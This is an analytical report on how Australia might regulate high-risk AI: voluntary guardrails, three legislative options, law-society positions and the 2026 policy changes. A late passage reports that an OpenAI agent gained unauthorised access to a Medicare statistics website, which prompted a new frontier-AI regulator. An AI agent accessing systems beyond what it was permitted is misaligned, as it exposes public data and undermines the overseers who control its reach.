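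On balance, outside assessment is worth its cost where a system can seriously harm people who have no say in its use, as a CV scanner can. Since there are too few assessors to check every system at once, the government could begin with these and allow self-assessment for the rest. The standardised measures the Society requested would help in both cases. If every vendor had to report selection rates for men and women in the same way, a regulator could compare self-assessments and pick out the doubtful ones.

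### From ten voluntary guardrails to six practices

The National AI Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) shared nine of the ten duties, but its tenth guardrail covered engagement with the people a system affects instead of conformity assessment. The Centre, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, updated the standard on 21 October 2025. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and addressed developers as well as deployers. According to the Department's *Supporting safer AI adoption*, industry had asked for clearer and simpler advice.

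The National AI Centre now advises organisations to decide who is accountable, understand and plan for impacts, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor their systems, and maintain human control. Guardrails 1, 2, 4 and 5 are easy to recognise in this list, and guardrails 6 and 8 both involve sharing information. Data governance, challenges and record-keeping no longer have their own headings. But the law firm Allens explains in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) that the Centre built the old standard's practices into a longer version of the guidance, for organisations with high-risk uses, technical development capabilities or mature governance, and published a document that matches the old practices to the new.

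Nine of the ten proposed duties therefore remain as voluntary advice. The tenth, conformity assessment, was never part of that advice. A vendor that follows the guidance would test its CV scanner but would not need a certificate to sell it. In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey cited by the law firm Maddocks, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. Simpler guidance may help organisations that found the old standard confusing, but it gives no new reason to test to a vendor that wants to save money on testing.

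## Which law should carry the guardrails, and who would enforce them

Only legislation could force that vendor to test its CV scanner, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources put forward three ways to write it:

| Option | Where the duties would sit | Who would enforce them | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific approach | In each relevant existing law | The regulator responsible for that law | Those the regulator already has |
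| 2. Framework legislation | In one new law, which takes effect once existing laws refer to it | The regulator responsible for each of those laws | Those already in each law |
| 3. Standalone AI Act | In one new law that applies directly | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing regulators | A new enforcement regime |

If the vendor makes only hiring software, no sector regulator supervises it, as one would if it sold medicines or lent money. General laws still apply, and the consumer regulator could act if the vendor lied about the scanner's accuracy. But nobody outside the company has to approve the scanner before it goes on sale.

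### Option 1: amending laws one at a time

Under option 1, each government agency would review its own laws and add the guardrails where they were missing. The Department saw several advantages: businesses already know these laws, a company that works in one sector would avoid duplicate rules, and the government could learn from early changes before making later ones.

Online safety law shows that an existing regulator can impose preventive duties fairly quickly, even on companies well up the supply chain. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asked the industry to change its draft code for search engines to account for generative AI. The Commissioner registered the code in September 2023, and it came into force six months later. Among other things, search engines must take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results. A second instrument,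 due to start in December 2024, put duties on platforms that distribute open-source models. But eSafety already had a statute covering internet services, and the duties dealt with a narrow class of illegal and restricted material.

The vendor has no equivalent regulator. If agencies added guardrails to employment or discrimination law, the duties would most naturally fall on the employer, which makes the hiring decision. The Department said option 1 could introduce duties before sale only where a framework already allows them, as the one for medicines does. That limit comes from the option's design, since Parliament could amend discrimination law to cover companies that sell hiring software. In practice, an agency would have to notice the gap and find time to fill it, and the Department warned that some regulators might not prioritise AI because they lacked resources or technical skill.

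The Law Society of New South Wales thought option 1 would slowly reduce inconsistency between laws. The Department expected it to increase inconsistency, and this view is more persuasive, because agencies that amend their laws separately are likely to define high-risk AI differently. The Department said the option would need strong central coordination to prevent this.

The model was Britain, where Rishi Sunak's government proposed in 2023 that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as fairness and safety, in their own fields. Even that government was considering binding rules for developers of highly capable general-purpose models, and in July 2024 its successor promised legislation on the most powerful models. More than two years later, a human rights committee was still asking for new AI legislation and pointing to gaps in the existing rules, according to *Human rights committee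 urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026).

### Option 2: a framework law

Option 2 would put the definition of high-risk AI and the ten guardrails in a single new law. The Department compared this with the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other Acts. The AI framework's provisions would likewise bind nobody until another law "activated" them by referring to them. Agencies would be expected to do this unless they had compelling policy reasons not to.

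The framework might classify the CV scanner's ranking of applicants as high-risk, but at first the vendor and the employer could both carry on as before. If Parliament then amended discrimination law to refer to the guardrails, the employer would have to monitor the rankings and handle complaints. The vendor would still have no duty unless the amendment also extended that law to software suppliers.

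The Department listed better coverage of gaps between laws as a benefit of option 2 and continuing gaps as a limitation. Both can be true, because a common definition would stop two regulators from disagreeing about whether the scanner is high-risk, and stop companies from exploiting such disagreements, but would not help where no existing law covers the company. The definition could also match those of other countries, which would help Australian companies that sell abroad.

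The Law Society of New South Wales made the same criticism more directly. It called option 2 a middle way, but thought it "unlikely to capture AI developers" because it depends on amendments to existing laws. The Society also said option 2 could expand the powers of existing regulators, whereas the Department described the framework as confined to the scope and powers those laws already had. If the amendments could widen regulators' powers, they could presumably extend the laws to developers too, but this would take the same slow, law-by-law work that counts against option 1.

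Employers could close some of the gap. A national retailer with a legal duty to monitor its hiring software could refuse to buy a scanner without test results, and a vendor that wanted its business would have to run the tests. A café with eight staff would not have that bargaining power. Even the retailer would have to take the results largely on trust, because a contract would not give a regulator access to the vendor's records.

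### Option 3: a standalone Act

A standalone Act would be the simplest way to cover the vendor. It would require the vendor to meet the guardrails before sale and give a regulator the power to enforce them. That regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The Department also expected the regulator to build expertise that others could use.

The main danger is overlap, since a company that makes diagnostic software, for example, might have to satisfy both the AI regulator and the medicines regulator. The Department proposed to let the sector's own law prevail where it met or exceeded the standard in the AI Act. The diagnostic company could then deal with the medicines regulator alone, while the CV scanner's vendor would answer to the AI regulator. Someone would have to compare the Act with every relevant law to decide where these exceptions applied. A new regulator would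 also take time and money to set up.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended this option. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, thirteen academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) agreed with the government that Australia's laws and its systems for enforcing them were unfit for purpose. If they are right about enforcement, that is a reason to prefer this option to option 2, because a framework law that relies on the same regulators and penalties would fix only part of the problem.

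The Department based option 3 mostly on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have left medical devices to existing law. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's Parliament was prorogued, so Australia cannot study how the exceptions work in practice, though the bill's failure does not show that they were a bad idea.

The EU's Act became law, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its main duties for high-risk systems before they had applied to anyone. The proposal gives some support to people who thought Australia should wait. However, the EU had staged its Act from the beginning, with bans first and most duties for high-risk systems later, so a single statute need not impose everything at once.

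### The Law Council's choice and its argument

The Law Council of Australia's objection to a comprehensive Act "at this early stage" counts against option 3, at least in a broad form, but is consistent with the other two options. The published summaries of its October submission do not show a preference between those two, but in its November submission on consumer law the Law Council preferred framework legislation.

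The argument for that preference seems to be as follows. The Law Council stated the first three premises, and the last two are a reconstruction of what it would need to assume.

1. AI is changing quickly, and organisations across the economy are adopting it, often while they are still testing it.
2. Guardrails that apply across the supply chain and throughout a system's life could make harm less likely.
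3. Evidence from Australia and overseas will grow and make a later review more meaningful.
4. A comprehensive Act passed now would be harder to correct than guardrails introduced through existing laws.
5. Existing laws can carry the guardrails to the companies that need to follow them.

The first three premises are reasonable, but they do not rule out a narrow AI Act. Option 3 would apply only to high-risk and general-purpose AI, where the Law Council was willing to have specific AI laws. The Law Society of New South Wales saw this limited scope as a point in favour of a standalone Act, though it also expected such an Act to overlap with existing laws and need frequent amendment. If by "comprehensive" the Law Council meant something like the EU Act, with its bans and its rules for lower-risk AI, its objection does not clearly extend to option 3.

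The fourth premise is partly right. If the definition of high-risk AI proved too wide, Parliament would have to amend one law under either option 2 or option 3. But a framework law has the advantage of letting the government start small. It could apply the guardrails to hiring, see whether they worked, and only then extend them to lending or insurance. That fits the Law Council's wish to see regulation introduced gradually. Parliament could do much the same by giving parts of an AI Act different starting dates, although it would probably have to settle more of the details in advance.

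The fifth premise is the weakest, and it conflicts with the second. The Law Council wanted guardrails across the whole supply chain, yet the Department and the New South Wales society both warned that option 2 might not reach developers. A default rule in the framework law could fix this by requiring developers that no existing law covers to follow the guardrails and answer to a named regulator. This would combine options 2 and 3 and keep most of the flexibility that the Law Council valued, since existing regulators would still handle the companies they already knew.

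### Principles, guidance and penalties

The Law Council of Australia did not name a preferred regulator or scale of penalties in its published summaries of the October submission. In its letter to the Law Council, the Law Society of New South Wales suggested the Australian Privacy Principles as a model. These are broad duties with legal force under the Privacy Act 1988. One requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold. The Act does not list every technique, but the privacy regulator publishes guidance on what reasonable steps may involve.

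A similar law for AI could require the vendor to take reasonable steps to test its scanner for unfair bias. Guidance could then recommend that the vendor compare selection rates for men and women. If a better test emerged, the regulator could recommend it without asking Parliament to change the law, as a technical rule in a statute would require. The drawback is uncertainty, because guidance of this kind does not bind the courts, and a vendor that skipped the recommended test could argue that its own method was reasonable.

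The comparison also supports option 3 more than the Society acknowledged. The privacy principles sit in one Act, apply directly across many industries and have a dedicated regulator. Under option 2, several regulators might interpret the same guardrail, and they would need to agree on guidance to give companies consistent advice. An AI law should not copy the Privacy Act's general exemption for businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, because it could exempt a start-up whose scanner ranks thousands of people.

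Penalties would vary under option 2 as well. A lender and a telephone company could use the same model to decide which customers to accept, ignore the same warning about bias and face different penalties, because each would be penalised under its own sector's law. Some variation is sensible, since a wrongly refused home loan usually does more harm than a wrongly refused phone contract, but these differences would come from penalties that Parliament had set for other kinds of misconduct. Federal discrimination law poses a particular difficulty because it relies heavily on individual complaints and compensation after the event, which the guardrails were supposed to supplement.

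### From a proposed pause to a new regulator

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent research and advisory body, recommended in August 2025 that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until agencies had finished looking for gaps in existing law. It wanted AI-specific regulation to be a last resort. The Law Council of Australia responded on 29 September with *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which supported the search for gaps and the last-resort principle but opposed the pause. It said steps towards the guardrails should continue "as a priority", in consultation with experts from different disciplines.

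These positions fit together awkwardly. If AI-specific rules are a last resort, it seems natural to finish the search for gaps before introducing any. The Law Council could answer that the Department had already found serious gaps in high-risk settings, and that a framework law would work through existing statutes. It would have more difficulty explaining why it also wanted technology-neutral solutions, since the guardrails apply only to AI. The Law Council again rejected a comprehensive AI Act, and in its summary it no longer limited the objection to "this early stage".

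The government did not go ahead with the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. The Productivity Commission's final inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), followed on 10 December. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, the government promised an AI Safety Institute to test new systems and advise regulators. The institute might find that the CV scanner was biased, but an existing regulator would still need the power to make the vendor fix it.

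Policy changed direction again in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The standards dealt largely with the power and water that data centres use, and the government also promised artists control over how their work is used in AI training. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* accurately called the shift from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework a reversal, but the new rules were not those the Department had proposed in 2024.

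Consumer protection took a separate path that looked much like option 1. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government published five priorities for consumer safety on 20 July. Under the list from the Attorney-General's Department, the communications minister was responsible for a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies design for safety, and the attorney-general was responsible for further privacy reform. Other items covered safety at work and possible changes to consumer law to deal with practices such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses customers' data to set what they pay. The consumer law item continued the kind of work the Treasury had begun in 2024 with its consumer law review, which the Law Council of Australia noted that year was meant to complement the guardrails.

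A security breach then led the government to propose a dedicated regulator. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, as So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, recounts. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, would have to:

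- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

Some of these duties resemble the guardrails on risk management, data security and accountability. Two are stricter than the 2024 proposal, which would have made deployers report incidents to developers and left open whether developers could assess themselves. The new rules would make developers report incidents to the government and require independent assessment, so self-assessment alone would not be enough. But none of the six duties matches the guardrails on telling people about AI decisions or letting them challenge the results.

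In 2024 the Department had also proposed requiring organisations to tell the government when they trained large, state-of-the-art models with potentially dangerous capabilities. This was in line with a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Medicare breach gave Australia its own reason to require reports from developers, although disclosing a training run would not have revealed what the agent later did.

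Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that legislation will establish the regulator, which will be able to enforce significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* says the standards bill will be introduced in early 2027, so the new duties are not yet binding.

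Like option 3, the plan has a dedicated regulator and places duties directly on developers, but it covers far fewer companies. It is easier to reconcile with the Law Council's views than a comprehensive Act would be, because it targets a specific risk. The government has begun with developers, the group that option 2 was most likely to miss.

Most frontier developers are overseas, which could make enforcement harder. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain. She wanted to attract the computing power used to train models, and reportedly saw copyright licensing as the main barrier. More local training would give the regulator more to inspect, but her claim is too strong, because a company that wants Australian customers has a reason to obey Australian rules wherever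 it trains its models, provided the penalties are large enough.

The vendor of the CV scanner would probably be outside the new scheme. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the scheme as applying to companies that develop and operate frontier models, and a small hiring-software business is unlikely to be one. If the vendor built its scanner on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to allow independent assessment of it, but nobody would have to check whether the scanner ranked women below equally qualified men.
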